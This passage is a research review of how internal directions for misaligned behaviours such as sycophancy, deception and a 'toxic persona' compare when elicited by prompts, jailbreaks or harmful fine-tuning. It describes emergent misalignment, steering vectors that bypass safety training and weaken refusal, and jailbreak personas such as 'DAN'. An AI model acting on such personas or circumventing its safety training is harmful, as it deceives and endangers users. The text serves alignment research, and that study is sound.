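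Steering and prompting produced similar scores for traits, but steered replies were of much lower quality. Across all behaviours, steered replies averaged 44.0 for relevance to the question and 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 80 and 88 for prompted replies. A steered model can score highly for extraversion while ignoring what the user asked. Sycophancy and hallucination were among the misaligned behaviours that steering strengthened most relative to prompting. Safety training may make a model resist an instruction to invent facts, and a steering vector can bypass that resistance.

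A constant steering vector may also be unable to produce sycophancy on its own. It can push the model towards agreement, but the false claim the model agrees with changes with every conversation, so the model still has to get that claim from the prompt, probably through attention. Sycophancy under steering would therefore depend partly on the same steps as sycophancy under user pressure. By contrast, a model that lies without being given a falsehood has to produce the false content itself.

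## Trained-in behaviour compared with prompted behaviour

Fine-tuning can make a model sycophantic or malicious without any role, instruction or insistent user in the prompt. This makes it a demanding test of whether a direction represents the behaviour itself or the prompts used to elicit it. Directions from two kinds of prompt may agree only because the prompts share some wording, but shared wording can't explain why a direction built from prompts would also appear in a model whose behaviour comes from changed weights.

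### Persona vectors in fine-tuned models

Chen, Arditi and colleagues built persona vectors in 2025 for traits including evil, sycophancy and hallucination. *Persona Matters* (2026) follows their recipe:

1. For each trait, write five instructions that encourage it and five that elicit its opposite, to use as system prompts.
2. Ask the model 20 questions that give it a chance to show the trait, under both kinds of prompt.
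3. Filter the replies by trait and coherence scores and take the difference in means, as Moskvoretskii and colleagues did with text continuations.

To measure the trait in a fine-tuned model, researchers give it and the original model the same questions, without the opposed instructions. If $\Delta$ is the change in average activation and $\hat{v}$ the persona vector scaled to length 1, the shift in the trait is $\Delta \cdot \hat{v}$. Chen and colleagues found that these vectors predict and control the personality shifts that narrow fine-tuning causes, as Beckmann and Butlin (2026) report in *Where is the Mind?*

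*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) applied eight persona vectors to models trained on false answers in four domains. Dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism rose most, and rose further when the training answers were more wrong. These three traits also rose with the wrongness of the answers when the researchers ran the training texts through the original model. The vectors therefore respond both to false text a model reads and to the effects of training on it.

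A projection can track such changes without capturing most of what changed. If $\Delta$ is (3, 10) and $\hat{v}$ is (1, 0), the projection is 3, but only about 8% of the squared length of $\Delta$ lies along $\hat{v}$. Comparing whole activations, on the other hand, can overstate similarity. *Personality Vector* (2025) reports a cosine above 0.90 at every layer between a model prompted to have a personality and a model fine-tuned to have it. But even two different personas in Gemma 2 9B had a cosine of about 0.99 before researchers subtracted a baseline, so the high cosine is weak evidence that prompting and fine-tuning produce the same internal change.

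Steering can test whether a vector still works after fine-tuning. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised the rate of misaligned replies in Llama 3.3 70B from 0% to 40.7%. Adding an honesty vector from the original model lowered the rate to 24.2% with one steering method and 20.8% with another. The researchers conclude that the fine-tuning did not rotate the honesty direction. However, steering also raised honesty on a benchmark to at least 74.6%, above the original model's 56.3%, so the vector may simply increase honesty regardless of what had reduced it.

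Interventions during training suggest that a model can acquire a trait without the prompted direction. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that Chen and colleagues penalised movement along a trait's vector during training, but the model still acquired the trait through other directions. Preventative steering, described in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), adds the unwanted trait's vector during fine-tuning to reduce the pressure to build the trait into the weights. In one experiment that Nadaf cites, subtracting the vector instead raised misalignment in a 7-billion-parameter model from 24% to 51%, possibly because training compensated for the subtraction.

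### Persona features and jailbreak prompts

In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on narrowly harmful examples, such as insecure code, makes a model give malicious answers to unrelated questions. The effect largely disappears if the training data present the same code as material for a security course.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the features behind this effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the model's pretraining data, so its features predate the harmful fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code or incorrect advice, ranked the features by how much their activity rose, and steered with the top 1,000.

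The feature with the strongest effect on misalignment, called the "toxic persona" feature, responds to speech by morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Adding it also made the incorrect-advice training examples more probable, so training on them would tend to strengthen it. Other features also affected misalignment, including several for sarcasm, and different training sets strengthened different combinations of features.

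Wang and colleagues tested the toxic persona feature on jailbreak prompts. They collected 15,000 from a public dataset and used another model to pick out those that describe a transgressive persona in detail. The feature's highest activation on a prompt distinguished these persona prompts from ordinary instructions with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93. The feature is therefore unlikely to be the component that jailbreak vectors of all kinds seemed to share. Length may explain some of the separation, because a long prompt has more tokens on which a feature can reach a high value.

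The toxic persona feature is good evidence that a prompted and a trained behaviour have something in common internally. Persona jailbreaks activate the feature, but this doesn't show that they depend on it. To test that, researchers would have to suppress the feature and check whether the jailbreaks still succeed. The reasoning of misaligned models also hints at a connection. After researchers trained o3-mini to give incorrect advice, it sometimes called itself "AntiGPT" or "DAN", the name of a well-known jailbreak persona, in its reasoning.

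*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search in four open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. It compared models trained on harmful medical, legal or security answers with models trained on good answers in the same domain, to remove the effects of subject matter. Harmful training strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, manipulation and role play, and weakened features for refusal, safety and the assistant's identity. Most of the features that changed had no apparent connection with alignment.

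The jailbreak labels in this study are less certain. They come from automated explanations of the texts that activate each feature most, and the researchers then chose features by hand. Such a label describes what activates a feature most strongly, but not how well the feature separates jailbreaks from other prompts.

Steering supports some of the labels. Vetter and colleagues chose 126 features, and 25 of them produced coherent misalignment when added to a model. Features chosen at random from the same lists of strongly changed features almost never did. Adding a "harmful jailbreak persona" feature to Gemma 3 27B made 62% of replies misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. But subtracting the features that best induced misalignment did not always suppress it. In Qwen and Gemma 2, this failed to restore good behaviour across the three domains, so the fine-tuned models'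 misalignment evidently did not depend on those features alone.

### Fine-tuning as a constant shift

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, whereas steering with a persona vector changes its activations. Beckmann and Butlin point out that the two can be equivalent. A common fine-tuning method, LoRA, trains a small addition to the weights, which can end up adding the same vector $b$ to every activation. If $b = \alpha v$ for a persona vector $v$, the fine-tuned model is exactly the original model steered with $v$.

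Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, tested how much of the effect a constant shift in activations can reproduce. They trained Qwen3.5 27B on insecure code, then subtracted the original model's average activations from the fine-tuned model's on the same coding prompts. Adding these vectors to the original model made it comply with harmful requests even more often than the fine-tuned model did. The effect covered all 16 categories of request tested, not just coding. However, these tests measure lost refusal more than malice, and Cao and colleagues cite earlier evidence that even random vectors can weaken refusal.

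### Whether separate fine-tunes converge

If different harmful datasets all strengthened one persona, models trained on them should have similar misalignment directions. Soligo and colleagues found in 2025 that they did, with cosines mostly above 0.8. They computed each direction as the difference in means between a fine-tuned model's misaligned and aligned replies. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to training data in other formats. The table gives cosines averaged over layers in Olmo 3.1 32B and Qwen2.5 32B.

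| Model | First training set | Second training set | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Bad medical advice | Risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Bad medical advice | Insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Risky financial advice | Insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice | Unpopular aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice | The same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice | The same kind of preferences written as code | −0.12 |

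Rewriting the same medical advice as code lowered the cosine to 0.46, about as much as discourse format lowered the cosines between persona vectors. Noise may explain part of the drop, because changing the format of the training data roughly halved the rate of misalignment, which left fewer misaligned replies for estimating a direction. Li and colleagues give no split-half reliabilities.

An ablation suggests that noise is not the whole explanation. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction from the medical model raised it to 15.3%. Removing a random direction would show whether that rise is specific to the insecure-code direction. Even so, removing a shared cause of misalignment should have lowered the rate.

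High cosines between fine-tunes also need a control. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) trained 24 different traits into Qwen3 8B and measured each model's average shift from the original. All 276 pairs of shifts had positive cosines, even for opposite traits, largely because every shift included the same general drift from fine-tuning. This drift made up 52% of each shift's length, which alone would give two otherwise unrelated shifts a cosine of about $0.52^2 = 0.27$.

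Nadaf controlled for such drift when comparing Qwen2.5 14B models trained on medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. With a common component removed, the models' shifts had a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random weight changes. Soligo and colleagues' method avoids much of the problem because both sets of replies come from the same fine-tuned model.

The three models agree, but they are not independent replications, because they start from the same weights and learn from datasets that share an advice format. If the original model has one direction that is easy to strengthen, all three runs will probably strengthen it. We can therefore learn much about this Qwen model from its three fine-tunes, but little about how often the result would recur in other models. Repeating the experiment with separately pretrained models would be a better test than adding a fourth kind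 of bad advice.

### Where prompted and trained misalignment appear

Li and colleagues also compared models trained on insecure code with the original models when given either an "evil" system prompt or eight examples of evil replies. For each of 2,000 user prompts, they measured how far the original model's activation was from the average for the training data. They then correlated this distance with how evil the replies were.

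Across four models, the correlation averaged −0.75 after fine-tuning, so prompts that resembled the training data drew the most evil replies. It averaged −0.08 with the evil system prompt and 0.43 with the examples. The researchers conclude that emergent misalignment differs fundamentally from a prompted change of persona.

The averages hide large differences between models. In Olmo, the correlation was −0.66 with the system prompt and −0.65 after fine-tuning, while in Gemma 3 27B it was 0.69 with the system prompt. The result also concerns when the behaviour appears, not what produces it. A system prompt is present in every conversation, whereas fine-tuning may activate the same persona only when a question resembles the training data. To test whether the internal basis differs, researchers would need to compare activations on questions where both methods produce evil replies.

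Other evidence suggests that training itself is not the important difference. Beckmann and Butlin describe experiments in which models took on historical roles through prompts, examples or ordinary character training. All three methods left the models' representations of truth largely intact, but emergent misalignment changed them more broadly.

### Shared attention heads

Similar directions could still come from different components. Haseeb and Tahir looked for the attention heads responsible for misalignment in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), using three versions of Qwen2.5 3B fine-tuned on medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. They inserted each head's output from a fine-tuned model into the original model and measured how far this moved the layer 23 activation towards the misalignment direction.

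Three heads appeared in the top five for every model, two in layer 21 and one in layer 18. Lists of five heads drawn at random from the 368 candidates would almost never share three. But the method makes agreement more likely, because the researchers built all three directions from the same 50 pairs of replies, which the medical model had written.

Replacing the heads' outputs during generation is a better test. The table shows the percentage of misaligned replies, from 16 replies to each of nine prompts.

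| Model trained on | Unmodified | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Financial advice | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Extreme-sports advice | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

The replacements came from the original model, so the changes training made to the heads contribute to misalignment in all three models. These changes matter least in the medical model, where more than half the misalignment remained after the replacement.

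To find out whether the three shared heads also do the same job, Haseeb and Tahir moved their outputs between fine-tuned models. They measured how much a model prefers a misaligned reply to an aligned one, and calculated

$$\frac{S_{\text{donor}} - S_{\text{original}}}{S_{\text{own}} - S_{\text{original}}}$$

where each $S$ is the preference when the heads' outputs come from the model named in the subscript. In the financial model, the average preference was 0.013 with its own heads, −0.107 with the original model's, and −0.037 with the medical model's. The medical heads therefore restored 0.070 of the 0.120 lost, or 58%. Averaged over prompts, the six possible transfers restored between 59% and 119%.

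So the heads share locations and are partly interchangeable in function. The test used only nine pairs of fixed replies, all from the medical model, and did not measure whether the transferred heads produce misalignment in new text. Repeating it with a donor trained on good medical advice would show whether the heads carry misalignment specifically or a more general effect of learning to give advice.

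### Removing a persona subspace during training

Nadaf provides the most direct test of whether trained-in misalignment depends on something found by prompting. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf had Qwen2.5 14B read the same reply under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as cautious. The reply's wording therefore could not cause the difference in activations. The main directions of this difference formed a four-dimensional subspace for each of four domains, and these subspaces overlapped far more than random ones would.

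Nadaf then removed the persona subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. Misaligned replies fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size left them at 27.5%. Adding the persona subspace to the original model made up to 45.4% of its replies misaligned. In this model, adding a subspace found by prompting can cause misalignment, and removing that subspace during fine-tuning can prevent it.

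Removing the subspace from the weight gradient had no such effect. The gradient determines how training changes the weights, so this intervention stops the affected weights from learning to write along the subspace directly. Misalignment was 26.6% with the intervention and 26.7% without it. The two experiments are not exactly comparable, because Nadaf trained fewer kinds of weights in the gradient experiment, but each has its own control.

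A likely explanation is that training can reach the subspace indirectly. For example, an early layer could learn to write along a direction $q$ outside the subspace, which a later layer already turns into activity along a persona direction $p$. Blocking weight changes along $p$ would not stop this, but removing $p$ from the activations would. The persona component made up only 0.3% of the weight changes in Nadaf's fine-tuned models, and deleting it afterwards did not reduce misalignment. Training can therefore produce a behaviour through the same activations as a prompt does, even when the weights change in directions that look unrelated to that behaviour.

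The timing of the removal also matters. When Nadaf removed the subspace only while an already misaligned model generated replies, misalignment fell by about 36%. The remaining misalignment may have other causes, or removing the subspace at that stage may be less effective.

Removing the subspace during training also eliminated the bad advice that the model was supposed to learn to give, which makes the result harder to interpret. The intervention may have blocked misalignment specifically, or it may have left the model unable to represent a reckless character at all. Nadaf did not test whether the model could still play a reckless character when asked to.

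## What agreement can and cannot prove

Nadaf intervened on the training itself, but most comparisons between elicitation methods only measure how well two directions agree. Agreement doesn't prove that the mechanism is shared, because the two vectors may be similar mainly in something other than the behaviour. Nor does disagreement prove that the mechanisms are separate, since even very different vectors may have similar effects on later layers.

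### Different vectors with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that steering vectors are non-identifiable, meaning that a vector's effect on the outputs does not reveal which vector caused it. For weak steering, adding $\alpha v$ changes the logits by approximately

$$\Delta o \approx \alpha J v$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian, a matrix that records how strongly each logit responds to each activation dimension. The directions that $J$ maps to zero form its null space. If $v_0$ is one of them, then for any number $\beta$

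$$J(v + \beta v_0) = Jv + \beta J v_0 = Jv$$

so infinitely many vectors have the same effect as $v$.

Suppose activations have three dimensions and later layers read only the first two. Adding (3, 4, 12) or (3, 4, −12) to the activations then has the same effect on the outputs, because both vectors change the first two dimensions by (3, 4). But the cosine between them is (9 + 16 − 144)/169 = −0.70. If role prompts gave one of these vectors and user pressure the other, the two methods would seem, judging by the cosine alone, to work in largely opposite ways.

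This problem can arise even without a null space if a researcher measures only one behaviour. A sycophancy score is a single number, so weak steering with a vector $v$ changes it by about $\alpha\, g \cdot v$, where $g$ is the score's gradient. All vectors with the same $g \cdot v$ therefore have about the same effect on the score. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, this leaves 4,095 dimensions in which the vectors can differ. They may have different effects on politeness or length, so comparing more properties of the replies narrows the possibilities, but it seldom leaves just one.

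*Steer Like the LLM* reports that, for sycophancy in Llama 3.2 3B, vectors trained to act at one layer were nearly perpendicular to vectors trained to act at all layers together, although both kinds of steering had substantial effects.

Venkatesh and Kurapath make the stronger claim that most directions in activation space do not affect the outputs. Their evidence is weak. They counted the dimensions along which activations varied over 200 prompts, found 57 to 63 in Llama 3.1 8B and 116 to 139 in Qwen2.5 3B, and treated the rest as the null space. But 200 prompts cannot reveal more than 200 dimensions, and a dimension that ordinary activations barely use can still affect the output when steering pushes along it.

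The researchers' own measurements of logits also count against the claim. In Qwen, adding a random vector perpendicular to $v$ and equally long changed the logits 85% to 105% as much as adding $v$ did. A vector that lay mostly in the null space would have changed them much less. The researchers emphasise that replacing $v$ with a random vector changed the logits more than adding a perpendicular one did. However, two perpendicular vectors of length $r$ are $\sqrt{2}\,r$ apart, so if the outputs are equally sensitive to all directions, adding the vector should change the logits $1/\sqrt{2} = 0.71$ times as much as replacing $v$ does. The ratios in Qwen were 0.67 to 0.73. In Llama they were 0.47 to 0.68, so its outputs may be less sensitive to random directions than to $v$.

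### Equivalent vectors and ineffective ones

Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared two methods of extracting vectors. For five traits, including formality, sentiment and agreeableness, they computed the difference in means and the first principal component from the same prompts. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32 across the two models. They then steered with each vector, scored the replies with classifiers, and computed Cohen's $d$, the difference between the average scores divided by their standard deviation. They counted an absolute value below 0.2 as equivalence. Eight of the ten pairs met that standard, and the other two had values of 0.23 and 0.25.

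Two vectors that have no effect would also count as equivalent. The researchers report no trait scores for a random vector and do not show how far the principal component moved any trait. The pair they find most striking, for sentiment in Llama, had a cosine of −0.54 and a $d$ of 0.19. Reversing the principal component would be an easy check, because its sign is arbitrary. If the component controls sentiment, reversing it should reverse the effect. If it does nothing, and the difference-in-means vector is also weak, both the original and reversed components will look equivalent to that vector.

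The comparison may also be too imprecise to establish equivalence. With 100 replies per vector, as in the related test of perpendicular vectors, the standard error of $d$ would be about 0.14 if the replies were independent. An observed value of 0.1 would then be compatible with a true difference of nearly 0.4. To establish equivalence, researchers would need to show that each vector has a clear effect compared with a random vector, and that the confidence interval for the difference between the two contains only small values. The persona vectors from descriptions, dialogues and stories come closer to this standard, since they clearly outperformed random vectors in OLMo despite having cosines below 0.5.

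The general argument holds even though this experiment does little to support it. A low cosine between two effective vectors does not show that they work through separate mechanisms.

### Testing a vector against its competitor

The opposite error is to treat the similarity of two vectors as evidence about the behaviour they are named after. In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, Xu and Sun (2026) propose the competing-target test. It compares a vector with one built in the same way for a rival behaviour, and scores every reply for both behaviours.

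They applied it to two ethical frameworks: Kantian deontology, which asks whether an act follows the right rule, and act utilitarianism, which asks how much welfare the act brings about. For each framework, they subtracted activations under a neutral instruction from activations under an instruction to apply that framework. They steered three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on moral dilemmas, and another model scored each reply for Kantian and utilitarian reasoning from 0 to 1. If $K(v)$ and $U(v)$ are the two scores under vector $v$, the specificity of the pair is

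$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\,K(v_K) - K(v_U) + U(v_U) - U(v_K)\,\big]$$

Subtracting one vector's score from the other's removes any effect the two vectors share. A random vector cannot be used for this, because it has no general tendency to make the model reason ethically.

Switching between the two instructions changed the scores by 0.81 to 0.99 on average over 32 dilemmas. Switching between the two vectors changed them by 0.001 to 0.021, and even the upper bounds were less than half the smallest useful difference, which Xu and Sun had set at 1/12. In 5% to 33% of cases, depending on the model, the two vectors produced exactly the same reply.

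Here, too, the vectors' weakness could explain the result. The main experiment used vectors at only a sixth to a half of their natural length, and most changes in the scores were tiny. Even at full or double length, the pairs produced at most about a sixth of the separation that the instructions produced. But several intervals were too wide to rule out a useful difference, and in OLMo two pairs exceeded the threshold. The claim that the vectors are interchangeable is therefore well supported at low strength but only approximately true at higher strength.

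The geometry explains why they are so hard to tell apart. Any two vectors can be written as

$$v_K = s + d, \qquad v_U = s - d$$

where $s = (v_K + v_U)/2$ is their shared component and $d = (v_K - v_U)/2$ is the part specific to each framework. If the vectors have equal length, $s$ and $d$ are perpendicular. If the cosine between the vectors is $c$, the specific part then makes up a share $(1-c)/2$ of each vector's squared length. Xu and Sun found cosines of 0.85 to 0.90, so the specific share was only about 5% to 8%.

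For example, let $s$ = (4, 0) and $d$ = (0, 1). The Kantian vector is (4, 1), the utilitarian vector is (4, −1), and their cosine is 15/17 = 0.88. Suppose each unit along the first axis raises both scores by 0.05, and each unit along the second raises the Kantian score by 0.05 and lowers the utilitarian score by the same amount.

| Vector | Change in Kantian score | Change in utilitarian score |
|---|---|---|
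| Kantian (4, 1) | +0.25 | +0.15 |
| Utilitarian (4, −1) | +0.15 | +0.25 |

The utilitarian vector produces more than half of the Kantian vector's gain, although the Kantian vector would look like a success if compared with a random vector. In the actual experiment, the two vectors also moved each score similarly, though not always upwards, and two scoring models sometimes disagreed about the direction.

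The shared component seems to represent a request to apply some ethical framework, because it aligned more closely with a general instruction to do so than with a filler paragraph as long as the framework descriptions. This resembles the case of the sycophancy vector, which reduced all agreement because its examples had never separated deference from agreeing with the truth.

Vectors built in the same way can pass the test. Xu and Sun also built vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone. These had cosines of 0.2 to 0.5, so 25% to 40% of their squared length was specific. At double their natural length, each vector moved replies towards its own tone, with a specificity of 0.22 to 0.28.

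A small specific part of a vector can still affect behaviour more than its length suggests, so each part's effect needs to be tested directly. Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026), in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, built vectors for six occupations and found that 36% to 84% of each vector's squared length lay along a direction common to all six. In Qwen2.5 7B, steering with the whole vector raised the share of replies that fully expressed the occupation by 22.8 percentage points. The occupation-specific part alone raised it by 16.9 points, and the common part alone by 4.4. These figures don't measure the parts' relative importance exactly, because the study steered with the two parts at unequal strengths.

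Using $d$ alone helped less with the ethical frameworks. At its natural length it recovered about a tenth of the instructions' effect, no more than a random vector of the same length as the framework vectors. Scaling it up recovered a quarter to four tenths before the text deteriorated too much. Xu and Sun also replaced the last prompt token's activations at every layer with those from a framework instruction. This recovered at most 2% of the instruction's effect, so the model evidently kept attending to the instruction's tokens as it wrote. Many of the directions that researchers compare between elicitation methods come from the last prompt token, so they could agree even if the methods differ in what the model reads from earlier tokens.

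### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists faced a similar problem when they asked whether a questionnaire and an interview measured the same trait. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed two requirements: convergent validity, meaning that different methods of measuring one trait agree, and discriminant validity, meaning that measures of different traits do not agree too much. Testing both requires measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and comparing every combination with every other.

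One of their examples shows why agreement needs this context. In a study of schoolchildren, peer ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with peer ratings of honesty, but 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings reflected peers' general opinion of each child more than the child's courtesy.

For behaviour directions, behaviours replace traits and elicitation methods replace measurement methods. The following grid uses invented numbers to show the cosines between six directions, each with its own control examples. The diagonal shows how well two independent estimates of the same direction agree.

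| | Sycophancy: role | Sycophancy: pressure | Sycophancy: jailbreak | Deception: role | Deception: pressure | Deception: jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sycophancy: role** | 0.95 | | | | | |
| **Sycophancy: pressure** | 0.61 | 0.95 | | | | |
| **Sycophancy: jailbreak** | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.95 | | | |
| **Deception: role** | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.95 | | |
| **Deception: pressure** | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 | |
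| **Deception: jailbreak** | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.95 |

A researcher who studied only sycophancy would see the three values of 0.61 in the upper left. Because these values are far above chance and the estimates are reliable, the researcher might naturally report that sycophancy has a common direction under all three methods.

The sycophancy direction from role prompts has a cosine of 0.80 with the *deception* direction from role prompts, but only 0.61 with the sycophancy direction from user pressure. The cosine between the sycophancy and deception directions is 0.70 when both come from user pressure and 0.75 when both come from jailbreaks. All three cosines between sycophancy and deception are higher than any between directions for the same behaviour from different methods, so these directions reflect the method more than the behaviour.

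Directions that share neither behaviour nor method still have a cosine of 0.55. In this grid, sharing the behaviour adds only 0.06 for sycophancy and 0.04 for deception, while sharing the method adds 0.15 to 0.25. The 0.55 might come from length, a general difference between unusual and ordinary prompts, or something that sycophancy and deception really share. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found a similar problem in benchmark scores, where the main factor shared by many tests appeared to be a proxy for model size.

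If the upper-left values stayed at 0.61, but the entries for different behaviours under the same method were 0.15 and the entries that shared neither behaviour nor method were all 0.05, the same three cosines would be good evidence of a component specific to sycophancy. The two cases therefore can't be distinguished from the upper-left values alone.

Sycophancy and deception may be a poor pair for this purpose, because a model that endorses a claim it represents as false is doing something close to lying. Campbell and Fiske recommend including traits that should be independent. Adding a behaviour such as answering in French would show how much of the 0.55 is unrelated to dishonesty.

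Psychologists in 1959 mostly published only parts of such grids, and interpretability researchers do the same. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* compares vectors for mentioning four kinds of hint in Gemma 3 12B. Three of the vectors had cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 with one another and the fourth did not align with them, but the paper has no other behaviour for comparison. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) instead compares different behaviours under one method. Its vectors for running code, searching and asking the user had cosines of 0.32 to 0.64 with one another. *Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a full grid, with paraphrases and personas among the methods, but for comparing models' outputs rather than their internal directions.

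Sampedro Mazon and colleagues come closest to a full grid of directions. They built two vectors for each occupation, one from questions in its own field and one from questions in other fields. Across the two sets of questions, vectors in Qwen had an average cosine of 0.79 for the same occupation and 0.37 for different occupations. In Llama 3.1 8B the figures were 0.77 and 0.55, so the occupations are distinguishable in both models. But every vector came from a role prompt, and changing the questions is a much smaller change of method than switching from a role prompt to an insistent user.

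Their Llama vectors also show that a grid of cosines cannot establish how well vectors steer a model. The vectors were stable and distinguishable, yet steering with them raised success by at most 7 points, and had no clear effect when the model sampled its replies randomly. Researchers could address this with a second grid, steering with each of the six vectors under each elicitation method and scoring both behaviours. If the sycophancy vector from role prompts works under user pressure, it should raise sycophancy there more than the *deception* vector from role prompts does.

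### What each pattern supports

A high cosine between the directions that two methods find for a behaviour is evidence that the directions share a component, provided it exceeds the cosines between directions for different behaviours found by the same method. This comparison can show that the component is specific to the behaviour only relative to the alternatives tested, just as Campbell and Fiske point out that nobody can show that a measure differs from all other traits. For example, a sycophancy direction might differ clearly from a deception direction and still be a direction for politeness. A high cosine also doesn't show whether the component affects the model's replies.

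A low cosine between two methods' vectors is no reason to infer separate mechanisms if a vector from one method still works under the other. When steering transfers, later layers can produce the behaviour from either vector, as the null-space example shows. Successful probe transfer is weaker evidence, because the model may not use the information the probe detects. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), the direction that best separated conflicting instructions scored 0.156 for control over which instruction the model followed, compared with 0.530 for an average of several probes.

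A low cosine combined with failed transfer does not prove that the mechanisms are separate, though it seems to be stronger evidence for this. Campbell and Fiske list three explanations for this kind of result: both measures may be bad, one may be bad, or the trait may not be a single thing. For sycophancy, researchers can test the first two by checking whether each vector controls the behaviour under its own method. Even if both do, a general direction may exist despite poor transfer between pairs of settings, as it did for truthfulness. If joint training finds no such direction either, the behaviour itself may differ between methods; for example, a role prompt might produce flattery while pressure produces false agreement.

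Many directions can cause a behaviour even though the behaviour doesn't depend on them, as the refusal directions in Gemma showed. According to *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026), a direction that reliably controls a behaviour should pass both the addition and removal tests, but results often fall in between. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), removing a direction that could make replies derail lowered the number that did from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one experiment and from 23 to 5 in another. Removing a random direction changed the wording of most replies but preserved the behaviour. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) similarly found a direction that controls which language a model writes in, but removing it did not erase the model's representation of language.

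The useful experiment for elicitation methods is to remove each method's direction and test the behaviour under both methods. Suppose removing the role-prompt direction stops sycophancy under role prompts but not under pressure, and removing the pressure direction does the reverse. This double dissociation would be good evidence that the two methods depend on different things at the layers where the researchers intervene. If removing either direction stops the behaviour under both methods, the methods share a dependency. That dependency might be something general, such as the ability to follow the conversation, so the researchers would also have to check that other behaviours survive.

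Different directions can also act through one circuit, as the three refusal vectors did. This suggests that their effects converge after the layer where researchers add the vectors, but leaves open whether the elicitation methods converge when no vector is added. Discriminant validity matters for circuits too, so researchers need to check whether the circuits overlap less with the circuit for an unrelated behaviour. To show that sycophancy depends on the same circuit whether role prompts or pressure elicit it, researchers would have to disable that circuit under ordinary prompts of each kind and find that the model stops deferring but can still agree with users who are right.
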